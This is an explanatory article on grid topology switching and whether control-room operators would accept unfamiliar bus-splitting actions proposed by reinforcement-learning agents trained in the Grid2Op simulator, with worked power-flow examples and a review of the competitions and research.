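# Whether grid operators accept unfamiliar switching actions proposed by reinforcement-learning agents

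## Switching as a remedy for overloaded lines, and why operators use little of it

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the regional networks that supply homes and factories. The company that runs it is called a transmission system operator (TSO), such as TenneT in the Netherlands or RTE in France. In a TSO's control room, staff called operators, or dispatchers in some countries, watch the grid around the clock and order switching, which means taking lines out of service, putting them back, or changing how equipment connects inside a substation.

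In 2019 RTE launched a public competition, Learning to Run a Power Network, to find out whether reinforcement learning could help with this work. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error in a simulator which action to take in each state of the grid to maximise a reward. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys such agents, many of which work by switching and often choose switching actions that operators seldom use. To judge whether operators would accept these proposals, and whether they should, we first need to know what switching does to a grid and how control rooms use it now.

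Operators mostly make switching decisions manually, with some help from tools built on search and optimisation. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) described reinforcement learning for grid decisions as a research niche without substantial deployment. Three years later, *Network Topology Optimisation*, a benchmarking report by NESO, which runs Britain's transmission system, found only a handful of TSOs using machine learning for switching, all at an early stage.

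### Overloads and the N-1 rule

Current heats a line, so each line has a thermal limit, and a flow above that limit is an overload. An overloaded line can sag dangerously close to the ground, and the heat can permanently damage transformers and cables, so automatic protection or an operator will often disconnect the line before this happens. The power then shifts at once to the remaining lines and may overload them in turn.

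In *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading*, Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues (2021) simulated such a cascade in five-minute steps on a test grid of 14 substations. One overloaded line dropped out, and a second followed ten minutes later. Fifteen minutes after the first loss, two more lines dropped out together, loaded to 312% and 174% of their limits, and the grid blacked out.

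Equipment fails without warning, so a TSO cannot wait for the first loss before it acts. N-1 security is the requirement that the grid stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a transformer. A common way to measure it starts from the topology, the pattern in which lines, generators and loads are connected at a given moment. For a topology *g* in hour *t*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, compute the flow on each line *b* after the worst single outage, as a percentage of the line's limit. The largest of these percentages is the worst N-1 loading:

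LF₁(*g*, *t*) = max over all lines *b* of *u_b*(*g*, *t*)

A value above 100% means that at least one outage would overload at least one line.

The N-1 rule reduces usable capacity. Each of two identical parallel circuits must be able to carry the flow of both, so the TSO can plan on only half of what the pair could carry. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a design thesis written at TenneT, reports that Dutch operators sometimes temporarily allow N-1 loading of 100% to 120%. They do so more readily on overhead lines, which are cooled by the air, than on underground cables, and they know that a failure of the wrong element during that time will cause an overload.

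### Two remedies, one of them nearly free

Many overloads show up in forecasts a day ahead. European electricity markets clear trades as if each price zone had no bottlenecks inside it. Germany and Luxembourg form a single zone, with much of the wind power in the north and much of the demand in the west and south, so the TSOs have to relieve the resulting overloads after the market has closed.

Operators can also relieve an overloaded line through redispatch, which means paying generators to raise or lower their output. This is expensive. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, put the cost of congestion management in Germany, most of which goes on such measures, at €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024. Redispatch is also slow because it requires a lot of communication with the producers.

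The cheap remedy for an overloaded line is a topological action, which changes the grid's topology by switching existing equipment. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) point out in *Power Grid Topology Control* that the circuit breakers are already installed and can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. Each operation still wears the equipment a little and, according to Groeneveld and colleagues, carries a small risk of failure or human error. These drawbacks are slight compared with the cost of redispatch, so German law requires TSOs to use network measures such as switching before they pay generators.

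In Germany, switching is less developed than redispatch, even though it is cheaper and legally preferred. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026) reports that optimisation software there sets redispatch and the taps of phase-shifting transformers (devices that push power from one line towards another), while people often work out the switching by hand, which limits its scope and quality. Han and colleagues call the flexibility of network topology "highly underutilized".

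### What happens inside a substation

Topological actions take two forms. Line switching takes a line out of service or puts it back to redirect power flows. Bus splitting happens inside a substation.

A busbar is a heavy conductor to which lines, transformers, generators and loads attach. A double-busbar substation has two, and switches let each element attach to either one. A breaker called the coupler joins the two busbars. While the coupler is closed, the busbars act as a single node, and the power flows don't depend on which busbar each element is attached to. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two nodes, and power that arrives on one busbar can then leave only through the elements attached to that busbar. The operator first moves each element to its intended busbar and then opens the coupler.

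In a simple example, station G sends 120 MW to station T through substation S. Lines *a* and *b* run from G to S, each with a reactance of 2. Lines *c* and *d* run from S to T, with reactances of 1 and 3. Reactance measures how strongly a line opposes alternating current. Under the DC approximation, the simplified calculation that most planning tools use, parallel paths share power in inverse proportion to their reactance. Line *c* can carry 80 MW and line *d* can carry 100 MW, while *a* and *b* have spare capacity.

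With the coupler at S closed, the power from *a* and *b* combines at one node and then splits between *c* and *d*. Line *c* carries 120 × 3/(1 + 3) = 90 MW and *d* carries the other 30 MW, so *c* is 10 MW over its limit while *d* has 70 MW to spare.

Redispatch could fix this. Line *c* carries three quarters of the power passing through S, so the transfer would have to fall to about 106.7 MW. The TSO would pay a generator at G to produce 13.3 MW less and another near T to produce 13.3 MW more. Disconnecting a line would not help. Disconnecting either *a* or *b* would leave 90 MW on *c*, disconnecting *d* would raise the flow on *c* to 120 MW, and disconnecting *c* would put all 120 MW on *d*.

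The operator can now attach *a* and *c* to one busbar and *b* and *d* to the other, and open the coupler. This leaves two separate paths from G to T. The path through *a* and *c* has a reactance of 2 + 1 = 3 and carries 120 × 5/8 = 75 MW, while the path through *b* and *d* has a reactance of 2 + 3 = 5 and carries the other 45 MW. Line *c* is back within its limit, and no generator has changed its output.

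The drawback of switching appears when a line fails. All flows in the table are in MW, and the limits are 80 for *c* and 100 for *d*.

| Line lost | Coupler closed: flow on *c* | Coupler closed: flow on *d* | Coupler open: flow on *c* | Coupler open: flow on *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| *a* | 90 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| *b* | 90 | 30 | 120 | 0 |
| *c* | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
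| *d* | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

If *a* is lost while the coupler is closed, *b* carries the whole transfer and the flows on *c* and *d* don't change. If the coupler is open, losing *a* leaves *c* carrying nothing and *d* carrying all 120 MW, 20 MW above its limit. The grid is not N-1 secure in either arrangement, because losing *c* or *d* puts the whole transfer on the other. Full N-1 security would limit the transfer to 80 MW. But with the coupler open, four single outages can put the whole transfer on *c* or *d* alone, up from two with it closed. The worst N-1 loading is 150% in both arrangements, so that figure alone would not show the increase.

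Real substations have more lines, and a good split there can relieve an overload and survive every single outage. Finding one is the difficulty.

### How the choices multiply

Each of the four lines at S can connect to either busbar, which gives 2⁴ = 16 assignments. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, so half of these are duplicates and 8 remain. A substation with *n* elements on two busbars has 2^(*n*−1) arrangements, including the one in which all elements are joined. At S, the split above and the same split with *a* and *b* exchanged are the only two of the eight that bring *c* within its limit without overloading *d*. One of the others cuts G off from T.

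Ten elements at a substation can be arranged in 512 ways, and twenty in 524,288. The choices at different substations multiply. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues count 1,397,519,564 combinations of busbar arrangements for the 14-substation test grid on which they simulated the cascade. Each of the grid's 20 lines can also be in or out of service, which brings the total to about 1.5 quadrillion. Most of these combinations would break the grid into pieces or leave the flow calculation without a solution, but they still have to be identified.

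The number of possible topologies grows quickly even when only a few substations can be switched. Viebahn and colleagues simulated part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with a reinforcement-learning agent limited to seven substations. Changing one substation at a time gave about 200 valid topologies, changing two gave about 15,000, and changing three gave about 600,000. At one second per flow calculation, checking the last set alone would take about a week.

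People who plan switching have far less time than that. Staff at the two TSOs where Westerbeck and colleagues are testing a search-based tool pick topologies from experience. This takes them about 45 minutes in Germany and, where possible, under 30 in Belgium. The tool evaluates tens of thousands of candidates per second on graphics processors. Even so, its designers keep only a random subset of the arrangements at any substation that has more than 2²³ (about 8.4 million).

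People can check only a few switching options by hand. According to NESO, the result in Britain and among TSOs internationally is a longstanding manual practice in which operators execute one switching action, or in rare cases two, from options that staff have identified beforehand. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents, also describes operators changing topology by hand "based on historical behaviors".

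### Who decides, and how an operator tests an option

According to Koster, a regular operator at TenneT looks after one region, carries out switching, coordinates maintenance and handles the simpler overloads. A senior operator oversees the whole grid, takes over the difficult cases and decides on redispatch. Many operators worked in substations before joining the control room, and TenneT trains them itself because no outside course covers the job.

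Operators' authority depends on the state of the grid. In the normal state, they monitor the grid and can postpone maintenance that would cause problems. In the alert state, they may ask producers to reduce output and, if the producers refuse, pay them to do so. They may give producers direct orders only in an emergency or a blackout. They can decide on switching in any state, but for safety they must speak with anyone working on site before moving even a single coupler.

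Suppose the loading on a line rises past its limit. The operator looks at the map of the surrounding grid, picks a substation where a different arrangement might steer power away from the line, and enters that arrangement into the control room's software as a contingency study. The software calculates the flows with everything in service, then recalculates them for each outage on its list, with one element missing each time. The operator checks the loadings to judge whether the new topology relieves the line without creating a problem elsewhere, both now and under the forecast for the coming hours. If it does, the operator orders the switching; otherwise they try another option or turn to redispatch, as one operator whom Koster observed did after two reroutings proved inadequate.

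The study can test only switching actions that the operator has already thought of. In the minutes available, operators mostly think of actions that have worked before.

### The reference topology and its known variants

Operators therefore tend to return to a reference topology, the usual, well-tested arrangement of the grid. For TenneT's planning studies, Groeneveld and colleagues define it as the grid with all busbar couplers closed. They measure departures from it by topological depth, the number of extra busbars that open couplers create, so the split at S has a depth of 1. TenneT wants a day's switching plan to keep the worst N-1 loading low. It also wants to keep down the greatest depth reached, the number of topology changes and the number of hours spent away from the reference, three criteria that favour staying close to the reference topology.

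Operators have a reason beyond habit to keep to the default topology. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a "well-known and historically proven default topology" is the main way TSOs respect several limits that a flow calculation leaves out, such as those on short-circuit currents. Years of operation give operators confidence that the default arrangement meets these limits, but if they depart from it, somebody has to check all the relevant limits again. Operators have some of the same confidence in variants they have used many times, so they can add a few of these to their repertoire with little extra work, whereas a new variant has to be justified when they are already busy.

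The size of the switching repertoire varies greatly between TSOs and between voltage levels. *Scalable iterative algorithm for solving optimal transmission switching with de-energization* (2027), a journal article available ahead of its issue date, starts from the premise that TSOs use switching routinely. Its example is RTE's sub-transmission grid, the lower-voltage tier that feeds regional networks. Similarly, Koster reports that the Dutch 110 kV grid offers more scope for switching and less for redispatch, while control-room operators for the 380 kV backbone deal with cross-border flows and large blocks of generation.

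Geography matters too, because Britain's long, narrow landmass leaves power few alternative routes, according to NESO. So the claim that operators use little switching holds best at the highest voltages, for bus splitting more than for line switching, and for combinations of several actions at once, but it isn't true of every control room.

### Unfamiliar and unsafe

An unfamiliar action is a topological action that the operators on duty have seldom or never used in that situation, whether or not it is technically sound. If one team opens the coupler at S on every windy afternoon, the split is familiar to them in those conditions, but it may be unfamiliar to them on a still winter night, or to a colleague who has just moved from another region. The operators' familiarity with the split does not change its effect on the flows through *c* and *d*.

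An action is unsafe if it would leave the grid outside its limits, either at once or after an outage that the TSO has to be ready for. Familiar actions can be unsafe in this sense. When nothing else works in time, Dutch operators sometimes relieve an overload by isolating part of the grid. They know this manoeuvre well, and they know that it suspends N-1 security in that part until redispatch takes effect. An unfamiliar action can also be safe, since a split that none of the operators has tried may pass every check.

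In practice the two are hard to separate, because an operator who has never seen an arrangement also has no record of how it behaves, and a contingency study covers only some of the ways it could go wrong. Asking operators why they refuse a topology helps. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed candidate topologies to operators at European TSOs and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into a list of constraints for optimisation software. Some concern physical limits, such as branch currents and voltage angles. Others concern the operators' work, such as keeping the number of switching actions low and coordinating with neighbouring grids. Experience with a topology might remove some of the objections about the work, but operators would still refuse it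 if their objection was a physical limit.

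## How reinforcement-learning agents arrive at switching that operators do not use

Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues wrote their list of constraints for optimisation software. A reinforcement-learning agent trains without an operator to reject a topology and explain why. Researchers have studied what these agents propose almost entirely on simulated test grids rather than in control rooms.

### The competitions and the simulator

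RTE began the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions because bus splitting across a whole grid had proved too complex for existing optimisation methods. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes the first competition, which ran for six weeks. One hundred participants signed up to write programs to run a 14-substation test grid for one to three days at a time, using only topological actions. Later editions moved to grids of 36 and 118 substations, allowed redispatch, and added an opponent, a program that disconnects heavily loaded lines at unpredictable moments. The 2021 edition also scored how well an agent warned the operator of trouble.

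Since 2020 the competitions have run on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE that advances a grid in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives the state of the grid and returns an action. Grid2Op applies the action, loads the next demand and generation values, calculates the power flows, and returns the new state with a reward. An episode is a sequence of these steps, usually covering one week or four weeks.

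The rules imitate protection equipment and the pace of a control room. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020), a study from TU Delft, TenneT and RTE, used a typical set. A line loaded above 150% of its limit disconnects at once. If the overload is smaller, the agent has ten minutes to act before the line disconnects and stays out for 50 minutes. The agent can rearrange one substation per step and must wait 15 minutes before switching the same equipment again. The episode ends early, in a "game over", if a generator or any demand is disconnected, if the grid breaks into islands, or if the flow calculation finds no solution.

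### What the agent receives and what it can choose

At each step, Subramanian and colleagues gave their agent 324 numbers, including the power and voltage at every generator and load, the loading of every line, and the busbar each element was connected to, but nothing from earlier steps. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tried several inputs and found that their agents learned fastest from the line loadings alone. Neither the 324 numbers nor the line loadings included any record of how people had switched the grid before.

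The agent chooses from a set of allowed actions. Subramanian and colleagues allowed only bus splitting and required at least two elements on any busbar in use, one of them a line. This left 112 arrangements across the 14 substations, and the agent picked one at a time. Successive choices at different substations can still combine into more than 23 million topologies.

The 36-substation grid has about 66,800 possible bus-splitting actions, too many for most agents to learn from. According to van der Sar and colleagues, designers usually keep between 0.3% and 1.6% of them. To choose these, they usually run a program that tries every action whenever the grid is in trouble, then keep the actions that most often lower the highest line loading. This search replaces the set of actions that operators learn over years. People have sometimes added to the resulting list. One agent for the 118-substation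 grid had 2,000 actions from such a search and another 30 that experts at RTE had selected.

### The reward and the training loop

The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much of it as possible over an episode. For the first competition, Marot and colleagues scored the spare capacity on every line, and many later agents have trained on the same formula. If line *e* carries a flow *F_e* and has a limit *L_e*, its margin and the total reward are:

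*M_e* = max(0, 1 − *F_e*/*L_e*)

*R* = sum over all lines *e* of [1 − (1 − *M_e*)²]

A line at half its limit contributes 0.75, a line at 90% contributes 0.19, and a line at or above its limit contributes nothing.

Suppose an agent controls substation S from the earlier example. With the coupler closed, line *c* is at 112.5% of its limit and contributes nothing, while *d*, at 30%, contributes 0.91. If the agent splits the substation, *c* falls to 94% and contributes 0.12, while *d* rises to 45% and contributes 0.80. The two lines' total therefore rises only from 0.91 to 0.92, so the two arrangements score almost the same over a single step.

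If the coupler stays closed, protection disconnects *c* ten minutes later, all 120 MW moves to *d*, and after another ten minutes *d* disconnects too. Station T has then lost its supply from G, the episode ends, and the agent receives no more reward. An agent that splits S keeps receiving reward, so over many episodes training makes the split more likely. The split also makes more single outages dangerous, but this lowers the agent's reward only if one of those outages happens during training.

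The training loop can be very simple. Subramanian and colleagues used a neural network that assigns a probability to each action. They ran it for 20 episodes, adjusted it to make the choices from the five episodes with the highest total reward more likely, and repeated the process. After about 23 rounds, almost every episode succeeded. Most later agents use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more refined method that also makes well-rewarded actions more likely but limits how much each update can change the probabilities.

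Some rewards are cruder than the margin formula. Zetto and colleagues compared six on the 14-substation grid, and the best gave 1 for each step survived and 0 for a game over or an illegal action. Agents trained on it survived 7,937 of 8,064 steps on average. Those trained on a composite reward, which gave a little for staying close to the reference topology, survived 4,484. The composite also had terms for cost, overloads and spare capacity, so the comparison doesn't show that the closeness term caused the shorter survival. Van der Sar and colleagues list one other reward that favours restraint, by giving a bonus for doing nothing. None of the rewards on their list penalises the agent for the time an operator would need to check a proposal.

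### From a loaded line to a proposal

A trained agent does nothing most of the time because its designers set a loading threshold below which it stays inactive. Subramanian and colleagues set theirs at 95% of the limit of the most heavily loaded line. The thresholds range from 60% to 100% across the agents that van der Sar and colleagues survey. The threshold speeds up training because the agent does not have to learn to leave a healthy grid alone.

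Once a line passes the threshold, the network ranks the actions, and the program usually simulates the best few before choosing one. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, report that all ten of the best teams on both tracks of the 2020 competition did this, and that those using reinforcement learning "did not totally trust RL only decisions". The network mainly makes the search faster. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained one network to predict the highest loading after each action and used it to cut 66,978 actions on the 36-substation grid to 512 candidates. A second network then chose among them. The whole process took under a millisecond per step on average, while simulating every action took 184 milliseconds.

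A simulation of one step can miss an action that pays off only after a second or third switch. Tree search looks further ahead. Zetto and colleagues adapted it from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Their search begins when a line passes 98% of its limit. The current state is the root of the tree, each action leads to a branch, and a new node appears when the grid next reaches a critical loading. To decide which branch to explore, the program picks the action *a* in state *s* that maximises:

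*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *k* × *P*(*s*,*a*) × √(total visits to *s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*))

*Q* is the action's average reward so far in the search, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *P* is the probability that the network assigns to it. The constant *k* sets how much the search explores. An action that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried gets a large second term, which shrinks each time the search tries it. In the baseline version, the search stops after 250 simulations, or sooner if it has found 50 branches that lead to a long calm period. It then selects the action whose branch survived the most steps, and the network trains on that choice.

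The agent can therefore choose an action that raises some loadings at first if it leads to a calm week. Much of this ability comes from the search alone. When Zetto and colleagues removed the network's guidance, the agent still survived 7,220 steps and needed less training.

### Why the proposals depart from habit

An agent starts from a neural network with random weights rather than from what has worked before, as operators do. Some agents first imitate an expert, but in the agents that van der Sar and colleagues survey, this expert is a program that simulates the available actions and picks the one that results in the lowest loading, so no operator's decisions enter the training data.

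Researchers often want this independence from past practice. In *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025) write that the main advantage of reinforcement learning is its ability to find cheap actions that operators are "unaware of or unaccustomed to". Subramanian and colleagues used almost the same words five years earlier. After the 2020 competition, Marot and colleagues wrote that the best agents could extend knowledge of a grid's flexibility "beyond human capability".

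An overload can have several good remedies, and nothing in a typical reward favours the one operators know. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, compared a rule-based agent with a reinforcement-learning agent on the 36-substation grid. In one randomly chosen run, the rule-based agent relieved substation 16 by sending power to the south-east and north-west. The reinforcement-learning agent sent it north-east through other substations, to similar effect. An operator used to one route would have found the other unfamiliar.

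A reward that counts only survival also does not penalize an agent for switching more than it needs to, although each extra action gives an operator more to check and carry out. Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*, tested several agents on the 14-substation grid. When no lines failed, the agents differed greatly in how often they changed the topology but much less in how long they survived.

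Designers hand-code a few control-room habits into the agents. The 2020 teams programmed their agents to do nothing while no line was near its limit, to reconnect lines as soon as the rules allowed, and in many cases to return to the initial topology when possible. These rules keep the agent close to normal practice in quiet hours, but they have little influence on which split it chooses once a line nears its limit.

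A program that searches the same actions as a reinforcement-learning agent, with the same aim, can also arrive at splits that no operator has used. In the same competition, the runner-up on the 118-substation track used no learning, only simulations over an ordered list of 200 actions. Van der Sar and colleagues found that their best reinforcement-learning agents still performed worse than a simple program that picks the action with the lowest simulated loading. Operators' reactions to search-based tools are therefore relevant to reinforcement learning, as long as the objection is to the topology and not to how the program found it.

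### Simulator rules that real substations lack

Agents also learn to use whatever the simulator permits. In Grid2Op, an agent selects a finished substation arrangement and the simulator applies it within one step. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that a real bus split takes a series of operations, which their agent skips. An agent can therefore come to rely on rearranging a substation every five minutes, at any hour and without penalty. A real operator would still be moving elements between busbars and calling people on site after five minutes.

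The treatment of outages matters more. The basic Grid2Op rules only require the grid to stay within limits with the equipment currently in service, so an agent can earn full reward in a topology that is one failure away from a blackout. The loading threshold also ignores possible outages. An agent that acts only when a line reaches 95% loading would leave two identical parallel circuits at 90% each, far above the 50% that the N-1 rule allows.

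The simulations also omit or simplify other physics. Grid2Op automatically handles voltage control and the balance between generation and demand, and Subramanian and colleagues left out dynamic behaviour in the first seconds after a disturbance. Until recently, every substation in Grid2Op had exactly two busbars. A split that passes in the simulator may therefore fail a check that operators rely on the reference topology to satisfy.

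### How much agents switch, and where

Nobody operates the test grids, so researchers have no log of normal practice to compare with an agent's choices. Instead, they count how often agents act, how many substations they use and how far they move the grid from its reference topology.

The agent that Subramanian and colleagues built in 2020 is a useful early case because they published every sequence of topologies it used. It succeeded in 965 of 1,000 one-week scenarios on the 14-substation grid, whereas doing nothing would have succeeded in 297. The agent's success rate overstates how reliably it succeeds on a single attempt, because it had between 14 and 40 attempts at each scenario and needed only one success. The reasoning was that an operator could choose among its suggestions.

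In the best episode for each of the 965 scenarios, the agent switched very little. It made no changes in seven episodes, one in 342 and two in 601. Almost all of the changes were at two substations, because a single line caused every overload on this grid. The agent left the reference topology in 958 of the week-long episodes and returned to it in only one, where it soon left again. All 958 ended with at least one substation split. Subramanian and colleagues suggested checking whether such topologies might serve as better reference topologies. If so, operators would have one lasting change to validate instead of a new one every day.

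Agents switched more on the 36-substation grid, where an opponent was removing lines. Marot and colleagues counted the actions of the three best agents in 2020 over 24 one-week test scenarios:

| Agent | Substation changes | Substations used | Longest run of consecutive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place (Baidu) | 299 | 18 | 6 |
| Second place (Huawei) | 173 | 20 | 5 |
| Third place | 296 | 16 | 15 |

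More than 70% of each agent's interventions consisted of a single change, which is close to what control rooms do. But the long runs go far beyond the one or two actions that operators carry out. A run of fifteen changes, at one per step, takes over an hour and in this case involved up to seven substations. Marot and colleagues thought operators might prefer the winner's style, with a moderate number of substations and runs of medium length, but they did not ask any operators.

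Whether an agent returns to the reference topology depends largely on whether its designers made it do so. One of the two winning agents in 2019 drifted steadily away from the reference, which Marot and colleagues thought might harm it in long scenarios. The agents that Lehna and colleagues studied departed from the reference at up to three substations, then returned to it for much of the run. Van der Sar and colleagues tested a rule that sends the agent back when loadings are low, a habit operators already have. With the best settings, the rule raised the share of four-week episodes completed on the 14-substation grid from 78.6% to 88.8%.

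In the same experiments, the standard agent without that rule used about 28 different actions and reached a topological depth of 5. A version that combined the best design choices used seven actions on average and completed 94% of episodes, but it still reached a depth of 4. Operators could study seven splits in advance, but having four couplers open at once on a grid of 14 substations would be a bigger departure from the way they work.

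### The distance to a national grid

Zetto and colleagues' best agent, published in August 2026, survived 98.43% of the four-week horizon on the 14-substation grid, compared with 91.8% for a strong PPO agent and 10.5% for an agent that did nothing. The 98.43% is an average over the peaks of four training runs. Since a grid collapse ends an episode, a score below 100% means that some episodes still ended that way. The result is also little advance on earlier work, because one of the agents van der Sar and colleagues tested in 2025 had survived 98.7% of steps on a similar set-up.

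The small grid is therefore close to solved, at least while its lines stay in service. When van der Sar and colleagues added an opponent that disconnected lines, their best agent survived 8.6% of the steps and no agent completed an episode. The test partly explains this result, since losing certain lines makes such a small grid almost impossible to run. Marot and colleagues had left outages out of the first competition for that reason.

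Larger grids can survive more outages but are harder to control. Dogoulis and Cordy tested one method on three grids in week-long episodes of 2,017 steps, using only topological actions. Their agent kept the 14-substation grid running for the full episode and the 36-substation grid for 1,774 steps. On the 118-substation grid it lasted 435 steps, about a day and a half, while a specialised agent adapted from the winner of the 2023 competition lasted 718. The largest grid also had an opponent that could disconnect up to three lines at once, so size alone does not explain the shorter run.

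Tree search is also hard to scale to larger grids. Zetto and colleagues needed about 40 million training steps for a grid with 203 actions. A budget of 250 simulations was enough to try each of those actions about once, but it would cover only about 0.3% of the possible first moves on the 118-substation grid, which has some 73,000 actions. They note that real transmission networks have thousands of nodes.

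## Reasons operators have for refusing unfamiliar switching

Switching proposals on a real grid have to respect limits that are missing from a reinforcement-learning agent's simulator. Operators know many of these limits, so they may refuse a proposal because of information the agent lacked. Most of the evidence comes from projects that use optimisation or search software.

### Which limits software can handle directly

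Gardner and colleagues, at RWTH Aachen University, give a table of 14 constraints that a topological action has to meet in practice. The list comes from *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid*, in which Preuschoff, Fester and colleagues observed that switching affects some limits, such as voltage angle differences, more than other remedies do. The table also shows whether planners can write each constraint directly into a mixed-integer linear program, the type of optimisation model (linear equations plus yes-or-no decisions) that German TSOs use to plan redispatch.

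| Constraint | Direct? |
|---|---|
| Current and voltage limits, with and without outages | Yes |
| The same limits in neighbouring and lower-voltage grids | Yes |
| Grid stays connected | Yes |
| Equipment already scheduled to be out of service | Yes |
| Short-circuit current limits | No |
| System stability | No |
| Switching sequence | No |
| Requirements for restoring the grid after a blackout | No |
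| Equipment wear | No |
| Service life of switches | No |
| Availability of operators and maintenance staff | No |
| Fit with later planned switching | No |
| Effort of validating the action | No |
| Effort of carrying it out | No |

When an operator refuses a switching action, the constraint behind the refusal may still be possible to calculate. Some of these constraints are preferences with no sharp boundary, some are complicated sets of if-then rules, and for others the planners lack the data.

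Reinforcement-learning tools have the same gaps. *InnOpTEM*, the final report of a German project that developed four methods, one of them based on reinforcement learning, concluded that operators would still have to check the results extensively before using them, especially for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and shifts of power into lower-voltage grids. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration assistant, also based on reinforcement learning, that recommends switching in under a second. It names an N-1 analysis as the safety check, after which the operator evaluates the suggestions. NESO found no tool of any kind that handles thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale.

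### Why a split can be unsafe although the flows look fine

A flow calculation can miss some effects of splitting a substation. In the earlier example, 120 MW flows from G to T, and splitting substation S so that *a* is paired with *c* and *b* with *d* relieves the overload on *c*. But the split also increases the electrical distance between the two busbars, even though they may stand a few metres apart, as *Optimal Transmission Switching and Busbar Splitting in Hybrid AC/DC Grids* (2024) points out.

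That distance changes the short-circuit current, the surge that flows into a fault such as a line touching the ground. The surge is inversely proportional to the reactance between the generators and the fault. This example assumes that generators at G supply all of the current and have no internal reactance. With the coupler closed, *a* and *b* feed a fault at S in parallel, through a combined reactance of 1. With the coupler open, a fault on the first busbar draws current through *a* (reactance 2) and through *b*, *d* and *c* (reactance 6), which combine to 1.5. The fault current is a third smaller, so protection set for the closed coupler may react too slowly or fail to detect the fault. Elsewhere, a TSO may keep a coupler open because closing it would raise the fault current above what its circuit breakers can interrupt. If an agent proposed opening the first coupler or closing the second,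 the flows in normal operation would not reveal the danger.

Reversing a split can also be a problem. *Identifying Best Candidates for Busbar Splitting* (2025) explains that both busbars have the same voltage angle and magnitude while the coupler is closed. The voltage angle is how far the alternating voltage at one point runs ahead of or behind the voltage at another. Once the coupler opens, the angles diverge, and closing it again when the difference is large sends a sudden surge of power through the substation. In the DC approximation, the angle drop along a line is proportional to flow times reactance. The first busbar at S is therefore 75 × 2 = 150 units behind G, and the second is 45 × 2 = 90 units behind, a gap of 60.

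If line *a* now fails, all 120 MW flows through *b* and *d*. The second busbar falls to 240 units behind G, and T to 240 + 120 × 3 = 600. The first busbar is connected to T through the idle line *c*, so it is also at 600. The gap between the busbars grows from 60 to 360. The operator would now want to close the coupler, because *d* is 20 MW over its limit and closing would leave only a 10 MW overload on *c*. But the larger gap may prevent the coupler from closing, even though the split looked easy to undo.

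Stability concerns the first seconds after a fault. Generators near a fault cannot send out their full power, so they speed up, and the remaining lines must pull them back into step with the rest of the grid. The most power that can flow between two stations is roughly the product of their voltages divided by the reactance between them. After the loss of *a*, the reactance from G to T is 2.75 with the coupler closed and 5 with it open, so opening the coupler reduces the maximum power to 55% of its value with the coupler closed. A flow calculation describes the grid only after it has settled, so it does not show whether the generators at G would fall out of step before then.

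Similar margins appear on real grids. Donkiewicz and colleagues, who worked with the four German TSOs on an optimisation method, describe a forecast hour in which one outage would load two circuits to 132% and 130%. Their software proposed opening two couplers in one substation, which cut these loadings to 107% and 110% before any redispatch. The voltage difference across the open couplers was 7.3 kV in normal operation but 14.2 kV after an outage, just under the study's limit of 15 kV. The project still required an operator to assess the proposal.

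The list of outages may be incomplete, because software often saves time by testing only those that come close to overloading something in the existing topology. In one case reported by Donkiewicz and colleagues, another method had left out an outage that became critical after the switching, and only the final check revealed it. Busbars can also fail, and one of the two TSOs now testing the genetic search tool by Westerbeck and colleagues requires that a new topology not worsen the effects of such a failure. The other TSO currently evaluates the tool without that test.

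### Getting to the new topology, and living with it

Switching to a safe arrangement can involve unsafe intermediate steps. If *a* and *b* start on one busbar at S and *c* and *d* on the other, opening the coupler before moving any lines cuts G off from T. Order also matters between substations. Donkiewicz and colleagues describe two overloaded parallel lines. Disconnecting both relieves the congestion by sending power another way, but disconnecting only the first makes the overload on the second worse. An operator who got stuck halfway, perhaps because a switch jammed, would have a worse overload than at the start. In simulations on a test grid, *Optimal Topology Transition* (2022) found that switching in an unplanned order had a considerable probability of breaking limits along the way. Sometimes two topologies tied for the lowest generation cost, but the grid could reach only one of them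 safely.

Some switches have no remote control, so somebody has to travel to the substation to move them, then wait there or return later to move them back. That rules the action out as a quick remedy, even if the resulting flows would be good. Even with remote control, a split may require phone calls to people outside the control room. Operators in the German workshops told Donkiewicz and colleagues that some proposals "may not always be worth the effort", for example because of the coordination with power plant staff.

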